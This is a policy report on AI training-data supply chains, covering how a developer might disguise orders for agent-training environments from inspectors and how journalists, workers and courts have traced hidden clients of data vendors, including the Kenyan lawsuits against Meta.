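A vendor may know which company placed an order without knowing who the work is for. Dagher argues that checks on customers would be practical because data providers serve only a handful of well-known ones. Mercor's accounts support this for now, since AI model developers provided about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to startups and large companies outside AI. Its fundraising documents already list Citi as a customer. If banks routinely order simulated finance departments to train or test their own systems, a vendor will have less reason to suspect that such an order is for someone else.

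## How an order for agent training could be disguised, and what that would cost

There seems to be no documented case of a developer using other companies to disguise an order for agent training. The closest is the reported trade between American vendors and Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' summary of that reporting mentions no disguised buyer. The absence of cases is weak evidence, though, because training agents is legal, so developers have had little reason to hide it from governments, and a well-disguised order would not be in the news.

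Laundering an order means passing it through intermediaries until records further down the chain no longer show its true buyer or end use. A developer might do this if a rule allowed AI tools but banned agents. Four structures seem possible, each inferred from something companies already do, usually for lawful reasons.

Leading Chinese AI companies already buy data from outside partly to keep legal risk at a distance, according to a purchasing manager quoted by Z Finance who has long worked with them. Some of the work is on the edge of copyright and privacy law, and an outside vendor makes a convenient go-between. The manager's other reason is that the companies have budgets to spend. The legal motive is related to disguising an order for agent training, but it concerns how vendors obtain the data, not what the data trains.

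### What each company in the chain can see

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models these chains as directed graphs, in which each point is a dataset or a model and an arrow leads from one component to another made from it. If a lab trains a model on a vendor's dataset, the dataset is the model's parent. Anything further back along the arrows is an ancestor.

The owner of a component usually knows its parents and perhaps its grandparents, but not the whole graph. Hopkins and colleagues express this as knowledge of every ancestor up to *m* hops away, where a hop is one arrow. The owner can't see what happens between ancestors further back. For example, a company might buy a dataset to adapt a model without knowing that the seller had copied part of it from the model's original training data.

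Hopkins and colleagues trace a product back to its ingredients. A vendor has the opposite problem, because it knows who ordered its data but may not know where the data goes next. They do not apply their model in this direction, but doing so seems reasonable, since a contract gives each side information only about the other.

In a direct sale, the client is one hop from the vendor, and each intermediary adds a hop. With two intermediaries, the client is three hops away, so a vendor that knows only its own customer (*m* = 1) cannot name the client. If ten vendors supply the same client through intermediaries, each knows only about its own sale.

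An inspector with legal powers can ask each company to name its customer, but will reach the client only if every company in the chain answers truthfully. Starting from the finished model would not help much. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients blended in a soup rather than to Lego bricks, because it is hard to tell from a model what went into it.

### A buyer that is not the user

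One company could sign the contract while another uses the training environments. Corporate groups already buy AI services through foreign affiliates. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies confirmed they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which exposed a gap in US export controls. Nobody disguised these sales, and the sellers knew which groups they were dealing with.

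In a comparable case involving computing power, Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, citing the Financial Times, describes the two companies leasing data centres from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. A record of the chips' buyers would not have shown who was training models on them. In data work, Google's contract for Project Maven went through the staffing company ECS Federal.

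One report about training data itself is ambiguous. EconoTimes notes that Forbes saw communications suggesting purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what was bought. An employee's name on an order may mean only that the employee handled it.

The structure leaves evidence because the buyer of record has to look capable of using what it buys. Training on thousands of tasks takes engineers and a lot of computing power, so an inspector would question an order from a small consultancy that had neither. The contract may name the consultancy while the technical questions come from someone else, who also controls the login accounts and the computers running the environments. The buyer of record also has to get the money for the order from somewhere.

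A large bank or software company would be a more convincing buyer, since it might want the environments for itself. It would also risk more by letting the real client order under its name.

### An order divided among vendors

Big developers already split their orders among many vendors. Anthropic probably uses more than a dozen companies that build training environments, so an inspector can't treat the use of ten vendors as suspicious.

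Dividing an order hides its size. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) profiles a Paris company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices for training AI. A $1 million order would be at most 1 percent of Ooak's revenue for a year. A $10 million order could be nearly a tenth, and Ooak's managers would remember it. At Mercor, which has annualised revenue of about $2 billion, the larger order would be only half a percent.

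Splitting an order therefore makes the most difference at small vendors. But most small environment companies have three customers or fewer, so they probably know each one well and would notice a new customer that avoided their questions.

The parts of a divided order are also likely to resemble each other. Researchers told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills and rise smoothly in difficulty, which is hard to arrange if ten vendors each design their own. The buyer would need to give them a common plan, which would probably lead to similar instructions and grading formats. The dates might match too, since Kourabi and Patel report that contracts with the experts who write tasks typically last at least a quarter.

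No single vendor could see these similarities, but an authority that collected orders from all of them could. A match would suggest a common buyer but not, by itself, a breach. The authority would still have to rule out a lawful developer, whose ten orders would look just as similar.

### A false or vague end use

A developer could also order the work under its own name and state a harmless purpose. Figure Eight's customers did something similar when they told workers that a task would help machines recognise a product. Under a ban on agents, the obvious excuse would be testing, because developers of permitted tools would still need to do it.

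The number of tasks in an order can help show whether it is for training, because tests need far fewer tasks than training does. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article by 硅星人 about AI data companies, reports that SaaS-Bench has 106 tasks in 23 business programs. Mercor tested its version of Qwen on 480 separate tasks after training it on 1,928, and DeepSeek trained one model on more than 24,000. An order for 10,000 tasks would be hard to explain as testing alone.

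Splitting the order into smaller ones weakens this clue. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, has more than 1,000 tasks according to Kourabi and Patel, so an order for 1,000 could easily be for a test of that kind. An inspector would first have to find out that the orders had the same client, then add them up and compare the total with the size of a normal test.

Difficulty is another clue. A training task has to be one the model sometimes solves, and Barber and Denain report that a developer might discard it once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. A test can usefully include tasks that no model can solve yet. A buyer that rejects tasks because one particular model never solves them is therefore probably training that model.

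This evidence would appear more in messages and revised specifications than in the contract, as it did when OpenAI's order to Sama changed. It is not conclusive either, because testers also replace tasks that have become too easy, and one person told Barber and Denain that a training set might deliberately include some tasks with a pass rate of zero.

### Environments sold more than once

Resale could hide a buyer without the buyer having to place a special order. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人 that vendors such as Mercor already sell some datasets to several customers, which spreads the cost. EconoTimes, citing the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that vendors may also adapt or reuse environments. The practice resembles Appen's catalogue of recordings.

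In a disguised purchase, a lawful customer would license a shared environment and pass a copy to someone else. Data traders already act as middlemen. Z Finance describes some who can win orders but can't produce data, and others who have data but no customers, so the same job passes through several traders. This is ordinary trading and does not show that anyone passes on environments without the vendor's permission.

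This structure probably leaves the least evidence. The vendor's records end with the first customer, whose purchase was genuine. A vendor could put a small, harmless difference into each customer's copy, so that a copy found elsewhere would be traceable to the customer who leaked it. But 硅星人 reports that labs may rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000, which could remove the mark. An inspector would also need access to the second user's files to find the copy.

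Some environments are free, so a developer can get them without placing an order that would need to be disguised. Kourabi and Patel mention Prime Intellect, a company that publishes its environments openly and runs a hub where others can share theirs. Dagher's proposed rule for sales to Chinese labs would exempt open-source environments. If a ban on agents included a similar exemption, inspectors would have no sale of these environments to examine.

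### What the disguise would cost

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, a price in the middle of the usual range. One training team told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite capable in a specialised field, so an order of this size is plausible for an agent that does one kind of work. The order would cost $10 million. If the developer splits it equally among ten vendors, each gets a $1 million order, which is an ordinary contract in this market.

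If each order passes through two intermediaries, and each adds 25 percent to the price it pays, the total rises to $10 million × 1.25 × 1.25, or about $15.6 million. The developer also has to pay for the computing used in training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 a task from Mechanize, an environment company.

| | Open order | Disguised order |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $10 million | $10 million |
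| Intermediaries' markups | None | $5.6 million |
| Training compute | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $34 million | $39.6 million |

The disguise adds about a sixth to the cost, which is not much for a large developer. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at around $19 billion for 2026, and $5.6 million is about 0.03 percent of that.

The example leaves out staff, legal costs and the price of the original model, and it assumes that the tasks are as good as those from a direct order. It also assumes a markup of 25 percent, which may be low. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it charges roughly 50 percent more than they receive, although this markup also covers recruitment and checking. Two markups of 50 percent would add $12.5 million, more than a third of the cost of the open order.

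In Z Finance's example of a 5 million yuan Chinese order, intermediaries took most of the money. A leading developer in Beijing budgeted 50 yuan for each question and answer. The main contractor kept nearly 40 percent and passed the work to regional data centres at 30 yuan an item. The centres paid campus agents and chat-group organisers 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan.

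The developer in that case had a fixed budget, so the middlemen's share came out of the money for the work. The same could happen to a disguised buyer who refused to spend more than $10 million. After two markups of 25 percent, the vendors would receive $6.4 million, or $640 for each task.

The result also depends on the compute estimate. Mechanize sells environments, and a high compute figure makes expensive tasks look like good value. If the true figure were half as large, the open order would cost $22 million in total, and the markups would add about a quarter to that.

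Using shared environments changes the cost most. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so if an exclusive task costs $1,000, a shared one might cost $200 to $250. Ten thousand shared tasks would cost $3.1 million to $3.9 million, even after both markups. A developer that bought resold tasks could therefore pay much less than one that openly ordered its own. However, its competitors may already have the same tasks, and nobody would have designed them for its model.

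None of these structures hides the training compute, which in the example costs more than the tasks and markups combined. A developer would have to disguise it separately.

### The chance of tracing the order

In the example, two intermediaries stand between each vendor and the client, so an inspector has to follow three links to trace an order from vendor to client. If the inspector has an even chance of following each link, the chance of following all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If the developer sends the whole $10 million order to one vendor through one chain, the inspector has a 0.125 chance of tracing all of it.

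Dividing the order among ten vendors makes each part look ordinary, but if the developer uses separate intermediaries for each vendor, the inspector has ten chances to trace the client. Each attempt has a 0.875 chance of failing, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.875^10, or about 0.26. The inspector therefore has about a 0.74 chance of tracing at least one part of the order.

The developer would also need 20 intermediaries willing to keep a secret, and that many would be hard to find. It might instead send all ten orders through one broker, who alone dealt with the client. The inspector would then have a 0.25 chance of tracing any given vendor to the broker, and a 0.94 chance of tracing at least one of the ten. But only the link from the broker to the client would remain, and all ten routes would end there if the broker destroyed the records or refused to talk. The chance of reaching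 the client is 0.94 × 0.5, or 0.47.

Sharing a broker therefore takes away much of what the inspector gained from the split, though 0.47 is still nearly four times 0.125. The pattern depends on how easy the links are to follow:

| Chance of following each link | One undivided order | Ten orders, separate intermediaries | Ten orders, one shared broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
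| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | More than 0.99 | 0.80 |

The broker matters most when links are easy to follow, because almost nothing else then protects the client. If the links are hard to follow, the inspector rarely reaches the broker, so having a broker makes little difference.

The probabilities also don't measure how much the inspector learns. An inspector who traces one of ten separate orders finds a $1 million purchase, which the client may be able to explain. The chance of tracing two or more is only 0.36. A shared broker is harder to get past, but the broker's files could reveal all ten orders at once.

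All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often inspectors can follow a link. The calculation treats every link as equally difficult and every attempt as independent. A secrecy law that blocked one attempt would probably block others, which would make 0.74 too high. A helpful witness who had worked on several of the orders would make it too low.

The most doubtful assumption is that inspectors examine every order. Large orders attract attention, and avoiding attention is the main reason to divide one. If inspectors examined every $10 million order but only one in ten of the $1 million orders, the chance of tracing at least one of the ten separate orders would fall to 0.12, almost the same as for the undivided order. Dividing would therefore help the developer only if inspectors examined fewer than about one in ten of the smaller orders.

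### Practical limits on disguise

Disguising an order may do more harm by limiting feedback than by raising the price. Vendors need feedback from their customers to make good tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". A direct customer can tell the vendor what its model did and ask for a correction. A hidden customer must either send the results back through its intermediaries, which creates more records and reveals something about the model to each of them, or withhold the results and accept worse tasks.

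Messages may also become distorted as they pass between companies. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as a supply chain gets longer and wider. Their result is not about purchase instructions, but a lawyer's comment on a marking scheme could easily lose its meaning after passing through two companies with no legal expertise.

Quality control also gets harder. The contractors in the order from Beijing could use scripts to pad most of it because developers there usually check only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and 硅星人 reports that a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4 percent.

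If half of the 10,000 tasks in the example were useless and the developer trained on them anyway, it would waste $12 million on compute, more than twice the intermediaries' markups. It could avoid some of this by testing the tasks before training, but that is work it would normally pay a vendor to do.

A determined buyer might accept worse data, as lawful buyers already do. CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, say the environments that domestic vendors supply to leading Chinese labs are unreliable. They say the labs put too few people on the problem, partly because managers consider delays too costly. A buyer could also train its model to copy successful attempts. According to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, this can work where a reliable grader is hard to get, because a single good attempt is enough to learn from. The resulting agent might be less capable,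 but a ban would presumably still apply to it.

Dividing an order among ten vendors also involves more people who could talk, since each vendor has its own project manager, engineers and experts. Dagher points out that an American sanctions law already offers whistleblowers rewards of 10 to 30 percent, from a pool of $300 million, and that a few data firms employ tens of thousands of contractors each. However, most contractors could report only what they had built. Like the annotators in Kenya's informal chains, they would know the middleman at best. The intermediaries could name the client, but they are paid to keep quiet and might be breaking the law themselves.

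Information can get out without anyone deciding to talk. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses the 2026 hack of Mercor, which exposed four terabytes of data according to 硅星人. Developers also reveal information about themselves in job postings, which Ho (2026) used in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* to infer the strategies of Chinese labs. A company that claimed to build only tools but was hiring people to run large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated offices would give an inspector a reason to look at its purchases.

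The tasks may be the hardest thing to disguise. A vendor that builds an office full of working software and writes jobs that take hundreds of steps knows that it is making something for an agent, whoever pays. Some requests are even more specific. According to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent wanted to buy data for self-improving AI systems, among other things. Under a ban, a vendor asked for such data would have reason to refuse or report the order even if it didn't know who the client was.

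Many tasks are less revealing. A bug in a code repository could be practice for an agent that works alone for hours, or for a permitted tool that suggests corrections to a programmer. A spreadsheet exercise could improve an assistant that writes one formula at a time. Barber and Denain expect most of the demand to be for coding and office work, so the tasks that would be easiest to disguise are among those developers most want to buy. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector would have to find out how many steps the model takes on its own during training, and only the developer's logs are likely to show that.

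## How hidden clients have been traced

Journalists, researchers and workers have traced hidden clients in ordinary data work, though apparently nobody has yet had to trace a disguised order for agent training. Some of their methods identify the client, others reveal the end use, and a few only show where to look.

### Public contracts and information requests

Governments usually leave a record when they buy data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used such records to learn which US military agencies had paid Appen, when, how much and roughly for what. The records also revealed a little about the end use. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, both Somali contracts fell under "advanced research and development", the stage at which the military builds and tests prototypes. Air Force budget documents from 2015 show that the Air Force wanted its Rivet Joint spy planes to analyse audio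 better. That fits Appen's work on the planes but does not prove what the data was for.

Information requests added almost nothing. Besides the 720 blacked-out pages, the reporters mostly got no answer or were told there were no relevant records. Even the latest contract they saw, from 2020, took more than five years to reach the public.

Tracing clients through public records depends on a government being the buyer. When a private developer orders tasks from a private vendor, there is no public contract, and freedom of information laws generally don't apply to either company. Even when the buyer is a government, an intermediary can hide a company's involvement. Google's work on Project Maven went through ECS Federal, so someone searching for contracts in Google's name would probably have missed it.

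### Internal documents and payslips

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* notes that the documents behind Perrigo's article on Sama and OpenAI included workers' payslips. Some labellers already knew the client's name, but the documents also showed the price, the dates and the codes on the bill for the images. No labeller is known to have reported these details.

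A payslip names the employer, not the client, but it can help check other evidence. Perrigo could compare the labellers' pay with the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, and an inspector could use payslips to confirm that a witness worked for the vendor during a contract. CBS News later reported that its programme *60 Minutes* had seen documents showing the same $12.50 rate. These may have been the same documents, so the report is not necessarily independent confirmation.

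Perrigo's article appeared ten months after Sama's last delivery, which is fast compared with the Appen case. But an inspector can't rely on a leak, because somebody has to take the risk and can pass on only what they are able to copy. Even after the article, the public has only Sama's description of the instructions that changed the image order.

### Workers' requests for their own data

Tighanimine and colleagues obtained Sama's non-disclosure agreements through data requests, a way to get documents without a leak. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they helped five former moderators send such requests. Three had worked at Teleperformance in Kenya and two at Sama in Nigeria. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, but they sent at least part of the requested material after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations.

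Getting even that much was slow. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form linked to a no-reply address, and it sent one of them a broken link. The workers followed up as many as three times, but only one, at Sama, got anything more as a result. Four of the five eventually received a contract or a letter of appointment. Teleperformance also said it had deleted records such as appraisals, attendance logs and computer use. It does this 12 to 20 months after deactivating a worker's account, so it helps to start early when using this method.

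The documents were mainly about the employer, and Tighanimine and colleagues do not report finding a client's name in any of the contracts. Kauna Malgwi, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, got further by also writing to the client. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama did not tell her that it had shared her data with Meta, but Facebook sent her some of her data when she asked, and she took this as a sign that Sama had passed it on. Facebook holds data on anyone with an account, so the reply confirms the link only if it included details from her job.

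A worker who did not know the client could send the same request to every likely developer. This might work for Outlier's contractors, because Scale's privacy policy allows the company to give contractors' names to customers. It would fail if the developer had received only the finished labels, because the developer could truthfully reply that it held nothing about the worker.

### Company accounts

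Publicly traded vendors have to tell investors if they depend heavily on a few customers. Silva found intermediaries that got between 14 and 48 percent of their revenue from a single client. The loss of a client that large is hard to hide. When Google, which provided approximately 30 percent of Appen's revenue, ended its contract in 2024, Appen had to cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismiss at least 100 direct employees.

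Other vendors disclose that they depend on one customer but don't name it. Innodata, an American vendor, reported that one customer accounted for 58 percent of its revenue in 2025, up from 48 percent the year before. American accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. An outsider may still be able to guess who it is if the vendor's sales collapse in the same months that a developer says it is changing suppliers, because the two events are probably connected.

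Annual accounts are audited, cost almost nothing to read, and usually come out within months of the year they cover. But they leave out small orders. Ten percent of Mercor's annualised revenue would be about $200 million, so a $10 million order for agent tasks would be far below the 10 percent threshold even if Mercor were a listed company. The accounts also would not show what the customer had bought.

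They may be more useful for judging which vendors an inspector can rely on. A vendor that gets more than half its revenue from one client could hardly afford to lose that client by reporting it to the authorities.

### Job advertisements

Vendors often advertise for workers before a project starts, so an inspector could learn of a project from job advertisements earlier than from most other evidence. The most detailed study is of Mindrift, a Toloka subsidiary that recruits people it calls "AI tutors". Arends and Cleary investigated it for the Kenyan news outlet Africa Uncensored and explained their method in GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*.

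In late 2024, the two journalists began by sending each other screenshots of advertisements on LinkedIn. They tried to collect the advertisements with a commercial scraping tool, but LinkedIn noticed and sent warnings. They then found that the "apply" button led to Workable, a recruitment service that hosted Mindrift's original postings. They began copying the postings from there once a day. Each posting had a unique number, a title, a location, a description and a list of requirements.

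Between 16 March and 19 July 2025, the journalists found 5,770 Mindrift postings in 62 countries. About a tenth were in the United States, and South Africa had the third-highest number. The postings had only 238 distinct titles. The journalists first merged similar titles by hand, but decided that this relied too much on their own interpretation. They then grouped postings only when the requirements and descriptions were identical. "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor" and "Freelance English Proofreader – AI Tutor", for example, were the same role under two titles. This left 144 groups, so Mindrift posted each text an average of 40 times.

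Mindrift also often removed postings and put them back with little or no change. The journalists checked only once a day, so they could have missed a posting that appeared and vanished between two checks. They treated how long any single posting stayed up as statistically insignificant and relied on the overall volume and repetition of postings.

Workers' accounts suggest there was much less work than the advertisements implied. Tasneem, a South African who had been with Mindrift for more than a year, spent much of her day refreshing her screen. When the company announced a project called Elephant, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show interest, and those who were slow missed out. In July Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its Discord chat server. Blessing, in Nigeria, spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for her first task. Mindrift later blocked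 her account with about $140 still in it.

Arends and Cleary call this practice "labour hedging", which means recruiting a large pool of people to show clients that the company could handle a big order. Mindrift's website gives a similar example, in which a client suddenly needs 50 cybersecurity experts and Mindrift has already vetted them. The company told the journalists that it posts roles in many regions so that qualified people there can apply, and that the amount of work varies with demand. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the number of postings is a poor measure of how much work exists.

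An inspector who counted advertisements could therefore be badly misled. The vendor advertises one role in many countries, which produces dozens of postings, and reposting adds more. The vendor may not have a client yet, and the people it accepts may wait months for a task. The 144 groups are not a count of jobs either, because one advertisement can recruit hundreds of people. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* argues more generally that employers write postings to attract applicants and satisfy legal norms, and may not describe the daily work accurately.

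Mindrift's rivals advertise on a similar or larger scale. Outlier had more than 42,000 postings on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025, and DataAnnotation had over 5,000 on one day in July. If a ban on agents led inspectors to watch for advertisements, a vendor could easily hide the advertisement for a real project among thousands of speculative ones.

The Mindrift study was not designed to identify clients and did not identify any, but the wording of an advertisement can reveal something about the end use. In Toloka Annotators' *AI Trainer*, a more recent Mindrift advertisement, the clients are identified only as "leading tech companies", but the work includes judging how AI handles tasks such as online shopping. Catalitium's *Mindrift*, a job site's list from March 2026, includes a "Freelance Agent Evaluation Engineer". Both suggest work on agents, though the second may involve only testing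 them.

### A map made by workers

The African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit, mapped Africa's outsourcing firms as part of a seven-month project that ended in March 2025. Union members gathered information about companies from their own experience and the companies' websites. A data scientist put it into a common format, and the group discussed and corrected the map in weekly online meetings. Pidoux and colleagues say the workers' knowledge was essential because outsourcing firms use several names, change them over time and sometimes describe data work as "call centre services".

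The map released in spring 2025 covered 39 African countries. The project's own page, *DATA4MODS*, lists 78 outsourcing centres in these countries, eight of them in Nigeria. Pidoux and colleagues' paper gives 43 countries, probably because the group kept adding data.

The links to clients are much less complete. People of Color in Tech (2025) notes that the map shows only some clients, and Pidoux and colleagues had client information for seven of their 17 firms. They connect Hugo, an American outsourcing firm, to Google and Meta, and Sigma AI to Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. They do not rate how certain each link is or say whether it came from a website or a worker.

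A client's name on a vendor's website is reasonable evidence that the two have done business, though vendors have an incentive to advertise their most famous customers. It does not show when the work took place, what it was for or whether anyone in Africa did it. Some of the paper's other company data is clearly wrong, such as its figure of 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, which is more than Walmart has.

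The project also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them content moderators. Of the 68 who identified an employer, 15 chose Facebook or Meta, and 11 of those 15 also chose other companies, such as the outsourcing firm they had worked through. A union can evidently collect clients' names easily from workers who know them, but this could not have worked with Ismail and his friends, who transcribed Somali for Appen without learning the client's name.

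### Clues in the task

Workers sometimes identify a client, or think they have, from the material they work on. The strongest clue is a name on the screen, as in the Toloka workers' videos. Even with the names visible, the investigation took around four months and the team contacted hundreds of workers, according to the Pulitzer Center's account of the method.

Clues that don't include a name are much less reliable, because a clue can be typical of one kind of client and still point to the wrong one. The Kenyan annotators who saw Chinese-language videos concluded that their clients were Chinese. To use invented figures, suppose that Chinese developers order 100 of every 1,000 video tasks on a platform and use Chinese-language videos in 80 of them, while other developers use such videos in 90 of the remaining 900. A worker who assumed that every Chinese-language task had a Chinese client would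 be wrong slightly more often than right.

The people a project recruits and the rates it pays can also be misleading clues to the client. A request for selfies from people with darker skin suggests facial recognition, but many companies build that. Dias describes a project that paid US citizens $25 for documents, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The client might have chosen those countries because it planned to sell a product there, or because it wanted a varied sample.

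Software and instructions are often better evidence of the client's identity, as with OpenAI's Feather login page and the border-crossing task that made Kauffman suspicious. A more careful client could remove such clues by changing the login page or rewording the instructions.

### Speed, cost and certainty

| Method | Speed | Cost | Client | End use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | More than five years after the latest known Appen contract | Low for a search, higher for the follow-up | Near certain, if a government is buying | A short description at best |
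| Internal documents | Ten months after Sama's last delivery | High risk for whoever leaks them | Near certain, if genuine | The most detail, though files may be missing |
| Workers' data requests | Up to five months for a reply, after the workers had left | Little money, but legal help and persistence | Only if the client holds the worker's data | Little |
| Company accounts | Usually within months of the year's end | Very low | Large customers only, often unnamed | None |
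| Job advertisements | Before or during the work | Months of daily collection | Rarely named | Sometimes clear from the wording |
| Workers' map | Built within a seven-month project | Weekly meetings and a data scientist | Known for seven of 17 firms | Little |
| Clues in the task | About six months after the last Toloka task that reporters could date | Around four months of reporting | Near certain with a name on screen, otherwise a guess | Often broad |

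Job advertisements provide the earliest evidence but the least information about the client. Internal documents provide the most, but are available only if someone leaks them. The methods work better together. In the Toloka investigation, workers' videos supplied the clients' names and interviews helped to confirm them. GIJN recommends checking companies against sanctions databases such as OpenSanctions.

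The table probably makes all the methods look better than they are, because most of its examples are investigations that found something. Journalists seldom publish an account of a client they failed to identify, so nobody knows how often each method fails.

### Tracing a small team that builds environments

Most of these methods were developed for large, badly paid workforces. A vendor might instead have ten well-paid engineers and experts building a simulated office in which a client will train an agent. It would have no public contract unless the buyer was a government, and a young private company would not publish accounts that named its customers.

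Job advertisements would be scarce, because a team of ten can recruit people its members already know. Any that did appear might be more informative than Mindrift's, because one posting for someone to build office simulations and write automatic graders would reveal more about the end use than thousands of postings for English tutors. The vendor could hide the end use by advertising for an ordinary software engineer.

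Workers' videos and a union map would probably be of little help in tracing the clients of a vendor that employs small teams of well-paid engineers. Toloka's workers discussed their tasks in public because they worked alone and needed advice, but an engineer on a small team can ask a colleague. Well-paid staff also have less reason to join a campaign about working conditions, and some may own shares in the vendor.

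A request for personal data works as well for one person as for a thousand, but the client might receive only a software package with no names in it. The request would be more promising if the engineers had used accounts on the client's own platform, because the client would then have their login details.

The task would be the best evidence of the end use, and the engineers on such a small team may well know the client. The most promising way to identify such a team's client is through internal documents and the people who can explain them.

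Fewer people could supply them, however. Suppose that each person who knows the client has an independent 1 percent chance of talking in a given year. The chance that at least one person in a group of 36 talks is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 0.30. For a team of ten it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10. Each of the ten would have to be about three and a half times as likely to talk to match the larger group's chance. They may well be less likely to talk, because an employer can find the source of a leak more easily among ten people than among 36.

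One member of a small team could supply the specification, the messages about faulty graders and perhaps the invoice, which is more than most of Sama's labellers could. But if the order came through a broker, all of those documents might carry only the broker's name. An inspector would then need the power to make the broker identify the client.

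## Who can be required to name the client

Most legal duties in a data-work chain apply between companies that contract directly with each other, or between a worker and the vendor that hired them. A worker can use these duties to claim unpaid wages without learning who ordered the work. A few duties extend to the client, but they generally help only after something has gone wrong, or when the worker already knows whom to ask.

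### The Kenyan lawsuits against Meta

Former moderators who screened Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi have spent more than four years trying to hold Meta responsible for their working conditions. Daniel Motaung sued both companies in May 2022. Many of his former colleagues sued in March 2023, when Sama was about to make them redundant, and the labour court later combined the cases.

In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court recorded the moderators' evidence that their offer letters did not mention Facebook and that they learned who the client was during training. One of them, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, had applied from Ethiopia to be an Amharic-speaking call centre agent and was surprised when the interviewer asked what she found offensive on social media. Her offer letter called her a content moderator, a job she had never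 heard of. She flew to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter, before she knew who the client was.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland and do not trade in Kenya. It also said that Sama employed the moderators.

In an interim ruling in June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya disagreed. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, supplied the software, set the rules, monitored performance and calculated the pay, while Sama recruited and trained people and provided the building. None of the companies had shown him a contract that divided the responsibilities differently. He concluded that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent.

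Kenya's Court of Appeal set aside that ruling in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) because Ongaya had decided disputed facts before the trial. On the same day, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the court refused to remove Meta from the cases because a full hearing would have to settle whether it had employed the moderators. Nothias, a New York University researcher who reviewed the lawsuits in 2026, reports that a judge held Meta to be the "true employer" but does not mention that the appeal court set that finding aside.

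In April 2026, the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination about her sworn statement for the company, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. Nearly four years after Motaung sued, the court had still not set a date for the full hearing or decided whether Meta was liable.

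Another Kenyan court has relied on Sama's office to establish jurisdiction over Meta. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a case about posts during the Tigray war. The High Court held that it could hear the case because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued in December 2022. Sama ran that centre, and Meta told the court that the work stopped three months later. An outsourced office can therefore bring a foreign client within a country's jurisdiction, at least while the office is open and people know whose work it does.

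None of these cases revealed a hidden client. The moderators could sue Meta because they knew they were working for it, and they knew this from the same software and performance targets that made Meta look like their employer. Ismail and his friends, who transcribed Somali for Appen, would not have known whom to sue. A developer that buys finished training environments and never supervises the engineers who build them would look much less like their employer than Meta did.

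Even a lawsuit may not identify every company in a chain. Ongaya noted Sama's claim that Meta had hired another contractor, which had then hired Sama. If so, Sama was at tier two, and the tier-one vendor was still unnamed a year after Motaung sued. Ongaya expressed concern about employment relationships in which some actors "appear to remain anonymous". Nothias reports that Meta and the moderators tried mediation in 2023, but the talks failed. A settlement might have revealed even less than the lawsuit because it would have been confidential.

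If workers win such cases, future clients could have another reason to hide. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a claim worth about $28 million, and workers cannot bring a claim like that against a client they cannot identify. However, the moderators have also asked the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements invalid, which could help expose clients by freeing former workers to say whom they had worked for.

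### Disclosure that developers can refuse

Developers could publish lists of their vendors, but Dias, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, writes that large technology companies usually do not. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used for their models. The index is an academic scorecard of what AI companies disclose about their models. Its first edition, in 2023, covered whether companies disclosed where data workers lived, what they earned and which outside firms took part. The index has no legal force, so a company that withholds this information risks a low score and some bad publicity.

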